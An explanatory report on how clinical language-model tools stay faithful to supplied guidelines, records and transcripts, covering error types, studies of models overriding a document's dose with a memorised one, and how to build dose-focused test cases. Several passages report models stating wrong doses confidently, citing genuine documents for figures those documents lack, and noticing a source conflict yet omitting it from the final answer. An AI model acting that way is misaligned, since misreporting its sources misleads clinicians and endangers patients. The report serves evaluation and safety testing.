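# Faithfulness to supplied source documents in clinical language model applications

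## What faithfulness to a supplied document means in clinical use

Many clinical applications supply a document for a large language model, the type of text-generating system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to use in its answer, rather than relying on its training alone. The document may be a treatment guideline, a drug monograph, a patient's record or the transcript of a consultation. Faithfulness is the agreement between the answer and the document. An unfaithful answer may show a clinician a different dose or treatment threshold from the one in the document, worded as confidently as a correct answer.

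Researchers at Stanford University documented a similar case in early 2024. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, medical questions and let it search the web. One answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which treats cardiac arrest with a shock whose current flows in one direction. The cited page covered only biphasic defibrillators, which use less energy and send current in both directions. Four of the researchers describe the case in *Generating Medical Errors* (Stanford HAI, 2024) and warn that the mix-up "can matter greatly".

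The number may well have been right. *Network of Automated External Defibrillators in Poland before the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* cites a recommendation of exactly 360 joules for the first shock from a monophasic device. But a doctor who opened the cited page to check the figure would have found nothing about that device. In a second answer that Stanford HAI describes, GPT-4 wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, and cited a paper whose authors had concluded the opposite.

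Both answers come from a project called SourceCheckup. For *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) downloaded 1,200 web pages: 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, from UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, and five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into single statements and compared every statement with every page the answer cited. A statement passed if at least one page supported it. GPT-4 with web search did best of the five, but only 69% of its statements passed. Its answers contained about six statements each, and every statement passed in just 54% of the answers. Three doctors also scored 284 statement-page pairs. GPT-4's verdicts matched their majority view 88% of the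 time, and the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time.

These early measurements cover models that developers have long since replaced, and they need careful interpretation. The models chose their own web pages, which is a looser task than answering from a protocol supplied by a hospital. Some of the failed answers had no source. The scoring also grouped statements missing from the source with statements that contradicted it, so "31% unsupported" is not a rate of wrong doses. The later journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models and 800 questions. About 30% of statements from the newer GPT-4o with web search were still unsupported. Error rates for more recent clinical systems appear later in this report.

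### How a document reaches the model

The simplest way to supply a document is for a doctor to paste a page of a guideline into a general chatbot and ask a question about it. The doctor picks the passage, so at least one person has looked at it, but the hospital may not know this is happening. In 2024, Stanford HAI reported that one in ten doctors used ChatGPT in their daily work.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks the passages the model answers from. A developer first loads a collection of documents. When a clinician types a question, the program finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The answer usually includes a link to the original. SmartGuideline, a tool from the British company AutoMedica, works this way. Its collection holds guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's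 clinical guidelines, and part of the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference. It is for health professionals in general practice and hospitals, who ask it about matters such as doses, contraindications and referral criteria. This description comes from the *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) by the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, which runs the AI Airlock programme to try out AI products together with their makers.

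In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the "source document" could mean the full guideline or only the passages that the search program retrieves for the model. If the search misses the paragraph that gives the dose, the model's answer can agree with every passage it received and still contradict the guideline. To find out whether the search or the model failed, a tester has to keep a copy of the retrieved passages as well as the guideline and the answer.

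Record summarisation tools work from a patient's notes. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) lists one such tool, NHS England's Safe Summarisation, which drafts hospital discharge summaries. Hospital staff use the draft, and the patient's GP depends on the result. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), NHS England's team point out that the tool is creating a new document for a new reader, even though every detail should come from the notes. The model has to choose what to keep, and experienced clinicians often disagree about which details are essential.

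Ambient scribes write the original clinical notes. TORTUS, a British product used by doctors, nurses, allied health professionals and support staff, records a consultation and transcribes it. The clinician can type in facts that nobody said aloud. A language model drafts the note from the transcript and the typed text, another automated step checks for content that neither supports, and the clinician must review the result before it enters the record. In TORTUS's own study of real consultations, users typed in extra context 15% of the time, according to the MHRA's case study report.

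An AI scribe's source document is a transcript produced by speech recognition software. If the software transcribes the doctor's "fifteen" as "fifty", a note with "fifty" in it is faithful to the transcript but wrong about what the doctor said.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Factuality is agreement between an answer and what is true. An invented example shows how it differs from faithfulness. A hospital protocol sets the maximum dose of a certain drug at 3 g a day. The usual maximum, which appears in the textbooks and websites in the model's training data, is 4 g. Model memory is what a model learned in training, as opposed to what it receives in its input, so here the document has 3 g and the model's memory has 4 g. A nurse asks the hospital's assistant for the maximum daily dose.

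Which number is true depends on something outside the protocol. Perhaps new safety data have brought the limit down to 3 g and the protocol is up to date. Or perhaps the limit is still 4 g and somebody typed a 3 by mistake. Two possible answers and two possible states of the world give all four combinations:

| | The assistant answers 3 g | The assistant answers 4 g |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol is right: the safe limit is 3 g | Faithful and true | Unfaithful and false |
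| The protocol has a typing error: the safe limit is 4 g | Faithful but false | Unfaithful but true |

An answer of 4 g is unfaithful in both rows. It would put the patient at risk in the upper row and give the right dose in the lower one, and the nurse cannot tell from the answer which row applies. The defibrillator answer probably belongs with "unfaithful but true". *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research summaries, also counts a correct statement as unfaithful if the source lacks it.

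The correct answer also depends on how the question is worded. If a clinician asks "What maximum does our protocol set?", the answer is 3 g, even if that figure is a typing error. "How much can this patient safely take?" is a question about what is actually safe, and the protocol is only evidence for that. Clinicians will often ask the second question while assuming that the tool answers the first.

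Wu and colleagues give a practical reason to test faithfulness even though truth is what protects the patient. Medical experts may disagree about whether a claim is true, but anyone with the source open can see whether it supports the claim, and can then judge the source. Faithfulness also matters because a hospital may set a stricter limit for its own patients, and a model that gives the usual figure instead in effect overrules the hospital. But a faithful system repeats every mistake in its documents, so wrong and outdated documents need separate tests. Faithfulness is also only one part of quality. Wu and colleagues note that a program that only copied passages word for word would get a perfect faithfulness score.

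The 3 g protocol example is a conflict case, a test case whose source document differs from what the model would produce from memory. If the protocol and the model's memory both had 4 g, a tester could not tell from an answer of 4 g whether the model had used the protocol.

### Kinds of error

Suppose from here on that the protocol is right. An answer of 4 g is then a contradiction, because the source document shows it to be false. If the protocol doesn't cover kidney disease, and the assistant correctly gives 3 g but adds that patients with kidney disease should take half, the extra sentence is an unsupported addition, which the document neither supports nor contradicts. It may be good advice, but the nurse would wrongly believe that the hospital had approved it.

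An omission is a needed fact that the answer leaves out. If the protocol limits patients under 50 kg to 2 g a day and the assistant replies only "3 g a day", the answer matches a line of the protocol, but a light patient could get too much. A refusal to answer is also an omission when the document contains the answer. Published omission rates do not always cover both. For the SmartGuideline tests, MHRA's pilot report counted only failures to answer, while NHS England's team use "omission" to mean content missing from a summary, such as an allergy. A low rate under the narrower definition does not show that the answers were complete.

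Misattribution means taking a statement correctly from the document but applying it to the wrong drug, disease or patient. If the protocol lists a maximum of 1 g for a second drug, the assistant might give that maximum for the first. From a patient's record, it might attribute the mother's diabetes to the patient. A misattributed dose usually contradicts the document as well, but misattribution deserves its own name because crude checks can miss it. A program that searches the protocol for "1 g" will find that figure, even though it applies to the other drug. The published account does not establish whether the defibrillator answer was a misattribution, with GPT-4 taking 360 joules from the page's advice on biphasic devices, or an unsupported addition from the model's memory.

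Any of these errors can be trivial or dangerous. An error is major if it could change a diagnosis or a treatment decision, the same threshold used in the SmartGuideline tests. A wrong maximum dose is nearly always major.

### The term "faithfulness hallucination"

Most of the literature discusses these errors as "hallucination", a word that authors define very differently. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, include any misleading medical content that a model generates, wherever it came from. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* restricts the word to content that the transcript does not support. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* did not pool the results of its 21 sources, partly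 because definitions varied.

Researchers in language processing often divide hallucinations into two kinds. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* adopts a version in which factuality hallucinations contradict real-world facts and faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or the supplied context. Faithfulness hallucinations are "intrinsic" if they contradict the context and "extrinsic" if the context can neither confirm nor refute them. These categories correspond closely to contradiction and unsupported addition. Under this scheme, the nurse's 4 g answer is a faithfulness hallucination whether or not 4 g is a safe dose.

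UK regulatory reports use the phrase in other, inconsistent ways. MHRA's pilot report explains it in one place as correct information that is untrue according to the underlying source material. On the next page it means broadly correct information with references to sources that do not exist, and in a later chapter it means factually correct output outside the product's intended use. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* uses it in a fourth way, for accurate statements outside the system's intended scope or training data, a sign that the model is falling back on its general knowledge. Neither document is formal MHRA guidance or policy, but suppliers and hospitals read them.

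All four versions seriously narrow the term by requiring the statement to be correct, or broadly so. If the protocol is right and the assistant answers 4 g, the answer conflicts with its source and is also false. This is the most dangerous case in the table, but none of the four descriptions clearly includes it. A supplier could report few "faithfulness hallucinations" in one of these senses while its product regularly contradicted its documents. A buyer should therefore ask for the definition and some scored examples.

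"Groundedness", a common near-synonym for faithfulness, has a similar problem. In another project in the pilot, radiologists and a model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) rated short conclusions drawn from radiology reports. The radiologists took groundedness to mean that the content came from the report. The model judge also lowered groundedness scores for omissions, which the radiologists had counted under completeness.

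### Why doses and thresholds are a hard case

If the protocol says "The maximum is 3 g a day" and the model writes "The maximum is 4 g a day", only one character is wrong. An invented syndrome or a garbled drug name might make a reader stop, but this error will not, because the sentence reads like a normal protocol and 4 g is the figure the nurse is most likely to remember from training. The dose is wrong only because this particular protocol sets a lower limit.

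A model can also copy a number correctly but change the words around it, and these errors are just as easy to miss. "3 g a day" may become "3 g a dose", or "above 140" may become "140 or above", which changes the treatment of every patient who measures exactly 140. Replacing "micrograms" with "milligrams" multiplies the amount by a thousand.

Older prediction software could be wrong too, but its mistake was a wrong probability or category. A language model can place the mistake inside a fluent and convincing explanation, which, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes, makes it harder to recognise. Fluency is no guide to accuracy, because a language model builds its text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word, and the result reads smoothly whether the digit came from the protocol or from the model's memory (the next section covers why memory sometimes prevails).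 Unless the developer has added a warning, the nurse sees the same confident sentence in both cases.

A citation can make matters worse. A link to the protocol beside "4 g a day" looks like proof that the dose has been checked, and the link may well be genuine. In the Stanford tests, 99% of the web addresses that GPT-4 gave when it searched the web led to a working page. But the patient could still receive a third more of the drug each day than the hospital allows. Kim and colleagues put incorrect doses among the errors that can lead directly to life-threatening outcomes. To catch this error, the nurse would have to open the protocol and find the line herself, and she is using the assistant to avoid that search.

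## Why a model gives a different dose or threshold from its source

Each word, part of a word or digit that a language model predicts is a token. Before each one, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. A wrong dose can begin at a single one of these steps. Take the nurse's question about the maximum daily dose, with the 3 g protocol in the model's input and 4 g in its memory. The answer so far reads "The maximum is", and the next token will be a digit. These probabilities are invented:

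| Next token | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| "3" | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| "2" | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Without the protocol, "4" is 17 times as probable as "3", because the training text paired this drug with 4 g far more often. The protocol adds evidence for "3" without changing what the model learned in training. In this case, it makes "3" 2.8 times as probable as "4", shifting the odds by a factor of about 48 (17 × 2.8). If the factor had been below 17, "4" would still have been more probable.

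The answer also depends on how the software picks each token. If it always takes the most probable one, the nurse gets 3 g every time. Many applications instead draw the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so one answer in four would be 4 g. A tester who asked the question once would probably see 3 g and pass the system.

The same arithmetic shows why a very familiar dose is hard for a document to override. For an obscure drug, the odds from memory might be only 1.5 to 1 for "4" over "3", and a document with the same effect would put "3" ahead by 32 to 1. Real models do not apply one fixed factor, but in most experiments more familiar doses are also harder to override.

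### Inside the model

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) compared the probabilities of the memorised answer and the supplied answer in 31 openly available models. Their prompts stated a false capital city, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. The researchers also converted each model's intermediate state at each layer into token probabilities. In every model family, the probabilities of the two answers clearly diverged only in the second half of the layers.

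These models combine attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier parts of the input, with feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training. Work reviewed in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) traced answers that ignore a passage to two faults. Some attention heads lose the copied content while the answer is forming, and some feed-forward layers overwrite it with the memorised fact. Other researchers have labelled individual heads as "memory heads" or "context heads", but experiments that Fouilhé and colleagues summarise show that heads can swap roles when the conflict between passage and memory changes slightly. On this evidence, a developer cannot settle whether a model answers 3 g or 4 g by turning down a fixed set of memory heads.

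Larger models answered from memory more often in the capital-city study and in five similar sets of facts (the rank correlation between size and memorised answers was 0.53). This is partly because the smallest models had never stored many of the facts, so they had no memorised answer to give instead of the source's.

### An early test with altered doses

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), from the Stanford group behind SourceCheckup, ran a test on real doses. They sampled 500 drug pages from UpToDate and had GPT-4o write a question from each page with an answer in milligrams. After a quality check, 249 questions remained. Five more sets, on news, sports records, dates, names and places, brought the total to 1,294.

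Six models of the time answered each question from memory and then again with the relevant excerpt in the input. For questions about doses, the models received the original excerpt and, separately, ten altered versions with the dose multiplied by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10. GPT-4o rewrote the text around each new number. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. UpToDate listed 30 mg, and one model answered 20 mg from memory.

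| Dose in the excerpt | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (original) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

Most readers will be glad that the model ignored an absurd limit of 300 mg. But a hospital could deliberately set a limit of 12 mg for its frail inpatients, and this model would still have given 20 mg.

The olanzapine answers fit the overall trend, in which models adopted the excerpt's value less often the further it lay from the correct one. Models are therefore most likely to depart from protocols with unusual doses. A 3 g limit in place of 4 g is a small change by comparison.

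The researchers also measured how probable each answer from memory had been, using the models that reveal their token probabilities. In all six subject areas, these models followed the excerpt less often when their answer from memory had been more probable. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the share of answers that followed the excerpt fell by between 1 and 4.5 points.

The main results pool all six areas, so they are not error rates for doses alone. When the excerpt was right and the model's answer from memory was wrong, the models gave the excerpt's answer 79% to 90% of the time, repeated their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time, and gave an answer that matched neither 6% to 17% of the time. When the excerpt was wrong and the model's answer from memory was right, GPT-4o adopted the wrong value 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

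*ClashEval* rewards true answers, so it counts each adoption of an altered value as an error, and Claude Opus scored best. A faithfulness test would reverse that ranking, because Claude Opus departed from the altered excerpts in 69% of cases and GPT-4o in 39%. A buyer who wants an assistant to follow the hospital's own protocol should therefore be careful with a good score on this kind of benchmark. The researchers also warn that the rates do not describe ordinary use, because they deliberately included many errors in the dataset.

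### Why studies disagree on which number wins

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about how often models follow a false document. In one, from 2021, models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time. In the other, they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how the researchers made their false documents. The 2021 team swapped one name in an existing passage, so the surrounding text still fitted the original answer. The other team wrote fluent new passages that argued for the false answer throughout. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same effect in all 31 models they tested. Replacing a bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the supplied answer more probable, by a median of 19 percentage points.

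A hospital protocol that sets a local limit of 3 g and gives a paragraph of reasons for it is like the fluent passages. If someone has just typed the 3 g limit into a page otherwise written for 4 g, the protocol is more like the swapped names, and a model is more likely to override the limit.

A model can also be less likely to follow a source that it receives after it has already answered. Jeripity Venkata tested five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 450 trivia facts. When a false sentence came before the question, GPT-5.5 followed it 98% of the time and Claude 99%. When the model had already answered from memory and the false sentence came in the next message, the rates fell to 84% and 85%. For the best-known facts they were 71% and 72%. A nurse who asks a chatbot for a dose, doubts the answer and then pastes in the protocol is also supplying the source after the model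 has answered.

Instructions had the largest effect in that study. All five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only that document. When told to use their own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 followed the same document in 6% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 71%. A developer could conclude that one strict sentence in the prompt solves the problem.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified facts that each model held consistently, then wrote passages that contradicted those facts and set several tasks on the same material. The contradictions made little difference when the task was to copy out the relevant sentence. When the models had to answer a question from the passage, they did worse if it contradicted their memory, even when instructed to ignore their own beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the widest gap of the six models, scoring about 31 points lower on implausible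 contradicting passages than on passages that agreed with its memory.

The two results are probably compatible. Jeripity Venkata's document was a single sentence that stated the answer in nearly the words of the question, so the model could mostly copy it. GPT-5.5 also got only 62% of the trivia right without a document, so its memory was often weak or wrong. Sun and colleagues kept only firmly held facts and asked questions that required some inference. Many dose questions also require inference. "What is the maximum?" may need one line of a protocol, but "What can this 48 kg patient with poor kidney function have?" requires combining several, and at each step the model may use a remembered number instead.

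The effect of a passage's plausibility depends on what the model is told to do. Sun and colleagues also told models to answer from memory and added a contradicting passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89% to 34% when the passage was plausible, but only to 72% when it was implausible. When told to rely on the passage, models were not consistently more likely to follow plausible passages than implausible ones. The *ClashEval* pattern, in which models reject extreme values and accept milder ones, may therefore not hold under every prompt.

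RAG systems usually supply several passages, which can disagree. Sun and colleagues gave models two conflicting passages and expected them to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 60 out of 100 when the contradicting passage was plausible and 67 when it was not. Repeating a passage strongly increased the models' reliance on it, about as much as adding an explanation did, and the remaining mistakes tended towards the answer that appeared most often. If a search returns three copies of last year's guideline and one of this year's, the model is more likely to give the old threshold because it is repeated.

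Format can affect which of two conflicting rules a model follows. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of incompatible rules for the same calculation. When one rule was in formal notation and the other in plain prose, the models followed the formal one 87% of the time. Order mattered much less. In most pairings the models chose the second rule only 51% to 55% of the time, though this rose to 68% when the two formats were similar. The tasks were mathematical, so the figures may not apply to medicine, but they suggest checking any guideline whose dosing formula and explanatory text no longer agree.

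Even the wording of the prompt can determine whether a model gives the supplied answer or a memorised one. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the share of memorised answers from one model, Qwen3-14B, by up to 95 percentage points by rewording the prompt, for example from a plain question to a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". Unrelated text between the false statement and the question raised the share of supplied answers from 29% to 93% in one small model, but cut it by as much as 39 points in other model families. A single percentage for how often a model follows the document is therefore of little use. A hospital needs the figure for its own product, measured with that product's prompt, its documents and the questions that staff really type.

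### Wrong numbers that memory does not explain

A model sometimes gives the wrong dose because it uses the wrong part of its input, even when it has no competing dose in memory. Long inputs make this more likely. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes MedDEx, a system for planning cancer treatment in which fixed rules select one guideline and a language model works from it. When the researchers supplied all nine guidelines instead, agreement with the reference treatment plans fell by 15.7 points, the largest drop from any change they tried. The experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of the many similar but irrelevant thresholds in the eight extra guidelines. Either effect would be a reason to supply an excerpt rather than a full monograph, provided the excerpt contains the relevant dose or threshold.

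A model can confuse groups of patients and give a number that applies to a different group. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a 49-year-old man who was taking 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant, each day. The system flagged the dose as too high, saying that people over 45 should have no more than 20 mg. His maximum was 40 mg, and UK advice sets a 20 mg limit for people over 65. The published case does not show whether the system misread a document or recalled the wrong age.

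Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested this weakness on 28 models. They wrote questions from published drug-safety rules, then changed a patient detail, such as age, pregnancy or kidney function, so that a rule started or stopped applying. Average accuracy was 63.6% on the original questions and 45.1% on the changed ones, and every model did worse on the changed ones. On average, the models answered both questions in a matched pair correctly only 20% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 48% of the time.

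Most models were worse at dropping a warning than at raising one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 62% of cases where the change triggered a rule and 35% of those where it meant the rule no longer applied. The written reasoning often mentioned the new detail, but the answer did not change. The questions did not include the rule, so they tested memory and reasoning rather than faithfulness. Still, the same habit would do harm in a system that is given the protocol. If a model has learned in training to associate a drug strongly with a reduced dose in kidney disease, it may give the reduced dose for a patient whose kidneys are healthy.

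Tables can cause similar errors. When software converts a dosing table to plain text, the limit "2 g" can end up several lines away from its weight band, "under 50 kg", and the model has to match them by position alone. If it is off by one row, it gives the limit for another weight band or, if the rows list drugs, another drug's dose.

The best measurements of plain misreading come from patient records. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, built the ClinicNumRobBench benchmark from the vital signs of 200 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. They report 1,624 questions, but their subtotals add up to 1,424. A model can't answer these questions from memory, because the answers are individual patients' readings.

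The questions cover four skills: finding a value, calculating with values, comparing them (for example, finding when the heart rate first exceeded a threshold) and counting the readings that meet a condition. The same readings appeared as a structured list, in a fixed sentence template and in wording borrowed from real clinical notes. Seventeen models were tested. The table gives accuracy in whole per cent, with the structured list before the arrow and the note-style text after it.

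| Model | Finding | Calculating | Comparing | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 → 99 | 97 → 94 | 87 → 72 | 79 → 62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 → 96 | 97 → 93 | 95 → 83 | 83 → 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 96 | 96 → 92 | 94 → 79 | 74 → 62 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 100 → 88 | 97 → 94 | 94 → 77 | 77 → 63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 → 92 | 79 → 73 | 63 → 40 | 42 → 31 |
| MedGemma 4B | 98 → 91 | 71 → 69 | 2 → 2 | 16 → 15 |
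| UltraMedical 8B | 90 → 66 | 67 → 43 | 27 → 19 | 31 → 15 |
| Lowest of all 17 | 76 → 66 | 22 → 17 | 2 → 2 | 15 → 12 |
| Highest of all 17 | 100 → 99 | 97 → 94 | 95 → 83 | 83 → 72 |

The stronger models almost always found a single number in a tidy record. Even the best of them scored at least 10 points lower on comparing and counting when the text was messier, though the readings were the same. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, scored 2% on comparing, far below the original. The scoring required an exact date and time in a set format, which may partly explain this result, but several other medical versions also did worse than the general models they came from.

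Nguyen and colleagues investigated why performance dropped on the counting questions. Abbreviations such as "BP" and "HR" lowered performance, as did missing units, and the two together lowered it further. Changing the punctuation between readings had little effect. A unit such as "mmHg" probably helps the model connect a number to its meaning, so "120/70" alone is easier to misinterpret. Dosing text has the same weakness when a table gives the unit only in a heading, which the search program may omit from the text it retrieves.

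Nearly all models did worse at finding the first reading below a threshold than at any other comparison. Many treatment rules have this form ("reduce the dose if clearance falls below 30"), and a model that gets the direction wrong will apply them to the wrong patients.

### Why the error sounds certain

In the invented example, "The maximum is 4 g a day" would read the same whether the model gave "4" a probability of 0.25 or 0.99. The model completes the sentence in the style of the guidelines it learned from, which rarely express uncertainty about a maximum dose.

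Asking the model how sure it is works poorly as a remedy when sources conflict. *NOVA* (2026), a study of stated confidence in RAG systems, found that models still reported fairly high confidence when the retrieved passages included false ones. Adding unhelpful passages to a correct one raised the models' stated confidence on average.

Another approach is to look at the probabilities directly. Entropy measures how widely they are spread: on a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option is equally likely. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, treat one minus this entropy as the model's internal certainty and subtract it from the confidence that the model states:

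gap = stated confidence − (1 − entropy)

With the protocol in the input, the hypothetical probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.68, which gives an internal certainty of 0.32. If the model reported 95% confidence, it would overstate its internal certainty by 0.63, a large amount.

Qi and Lerman asked four models how far they agreed with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then presented counter-claims from sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. Two of the models expose their probabilities. In Qwen3.5-9B, the size of the gap was weakly related to how readily the model changed its position (a correlation of 0.18). In Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation with the size of the gap was only 0.04, but the correlation with the change in entropy was 0.19. These correlations explain less than 4% of the variation, and the useful signal differed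 between the two models. The test also measured opinions on a scale rather than the doses models give.

More encouragingly, *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between entropy and hallucination across 2,000 RAG answers. Sources supported 94% of low-entropy answers, while 72% of high-entropy answers were hallucinations. The researchers examined 100 of the high-entropy failures and traced 67 to retrieved passages that were on topic but factually contradictory.

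These findings are compatible if entropy detects uncertainty but misses cases where the model confidently overrides its source. Entropy is high when a model gives "3" and "4" similar probabilities. When a strong memory of 4 g overrides the protocol, "4" may have a probability of 0.95, so entropy is low. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) gives a programming example in which a model used a command from its training instead of the one in its supplied notes, with a confidence of 0.955. In another of its cases, confidence was about equally high for an answer that followed the notes and one that did not. An entropy alarm could therefore be useful, but the absence of an alarm does not show that a dose came from the protocol.

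Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice a conflict and report it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five current models do this, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model read a document that contradicted something it reliably answered correctly without help. Only about a third of the answers to multiple-choice questions mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers, while Claude mentioned it more often in its answers. Many chat products hide the reasoning from the user.

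On realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible, whose conflicts a reader would also be least likely to spot. A document that gives a limit of 3 g instead of 4 g would be among the more plausible. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to have kept their memorised answer, so the nurse may see a warning more often with an answer of 4 g than with 3 g. But Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, and a clinical product whose system prompt asks for brief answers could lose some of these warnings.

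Systems that work through many steps before answering can notice conflicting answers early on but leave the conflict out of their final response. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied five such systems on general research tasks. Mentions of the conflicting answers peaked in the first tenth of the work, and some of the more accurate systems recognised a conflict early, then gave a wrong final answer without expressing any doubt. Telling the systems to admit uncertainty often made them do so more, but it also tended to lower their accuracy.

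A model may cite a real document for a number that came from somewhere else. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced what leads one model, Llama-3.1-8B, to add a citation marker. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, swapped parts of the model's internal state between the two runs, and checked whether the marker appeared. This depended heavily on whether a name in the question also occurred in the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. A protocol for the right drug will always contain the drug's name, so the model could easily add a marker after a dose that came from its training data. The study used documents that either supported the answer or were irrelevant to it, so it did not measure how often a marker appears beside a number that the document contradicts.

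## Choosing what to test and building the test cases

Building a test begins with the source document, before anyone puts a question to the system. The tester reads the document and marks every statement that an answer has to reproduce. Suppose that the protocol with the 3 g limit reads in full:

> Drug A, adults: 1 g by mouth every 8 hours, maximum 3 g a day. Patients under 50 kg: maximum 2 g a day. Do not give to patients with severe liver disease.
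>
> Drug B, adults: maximum 1 g a day.

Even this short text contains nine kinds of statement that a model could get wrong:

| Statement | In the protocol | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 3 g a day is for Drug A | "Drug B: 3 g a day" |
| Dose | Maximum 3 g a day | "Maximum 4 g a day" |
| Unit | 1 g | "1 mg" |
| Route | By mouth | "Into a vein" |
| Frequency | Every 8 hours | "Every 6 hours" |
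| Threshold | 50 kg | "40 kg" |
| Direction of comparison | Under 50 kg | "Over 50 kg" |
| Patient subgroup | 2 g is for light patients | "2 g for patients over 65" |
| Negation | Do not give in severe liver disease | "Suitable in severe liver disease" |

Different errors on this list can do the same harm. An answer of "1 g every 6 hours" doesn't mention the maximum, but a nurse who follows it gives 4 g a day. A test with questions only about the maximum would miss this error.

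Each number on the list needs a note of what it is, because one page may give a starting dose, a usual dose and a maximum. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) extracted doses from American drug labels by pattern matching, which sometimes recorded a maintenance dose as a maximum or an adult dose as a child's. The paper then used a model to answer four questions about every number: whether it is a dose of this drug, whether it is the whole dose or only part of it, what kind of dose it is, and which patients it is for. A pharmacist can ask the same questions when drawing up the list.

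The list also depends on the type of document. In summaries of stroke procedures, *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found that naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of all hallucinations, and misidentifying the reopened blood vessel accounted for another 31%. The list should include side and body part for radiology summaries, and allergies and stopped medicines for discharge summaries.

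### Grading severity

The threshold for a major error, a possible change to diagnosis or management, comes from CREOLA, a framework and review platform built by TORTUS, the company behind the ambient scribe. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classes an error as major if it could have that effect when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. Assuming that nobody corrects the error stops a tester from downgrading a wrong dose on the grounds that the nurse will probably notice.

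In the TORTUS study, two doctors compared each sentence of a drafted note with the consultation transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They graded 44% of the hallucinations as major but only 17% of the omissions, a difference that a single error count would not show.

CREOLA also sorts hallucinations into four types: fabrication (content with no basis in the transcript), negation (denying a relevant fact), causality (an unsupported cause) and contextual (mixing unrelated topics). These types suit consultation notes better than guidelines. A changed number has no category of its own, so "4 g" in place of "3 g" would probably count as fabrication, along with invented symptoms. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed list that includes two categories a dose test needs: dosage errors (the right treatment with the wrong dose, frequency,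 timing or schedule) and threshold errors (the right action with the wrong cut-off).

Clinicians often disagree about severity. Farrow and colleagues had 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, judge 117 errors that models had planted in answers to health questions. Two people judged each error, and they agreed in 69% of cases on whether it would change diagnosis or management. This is barely better than the 68% expected by chance, given that reviewers called about 80% of the errors significant (0.8² + 0.2²). The planted errors were meant to be serious, so few were trivial, and agreement might be further above chance with an ordinary mix of errors. Even so, clinicians should settle the severity grades before they see any answers, using rules that leave little room for disagreement, such as "any answer that allows more than the daily limit is major".

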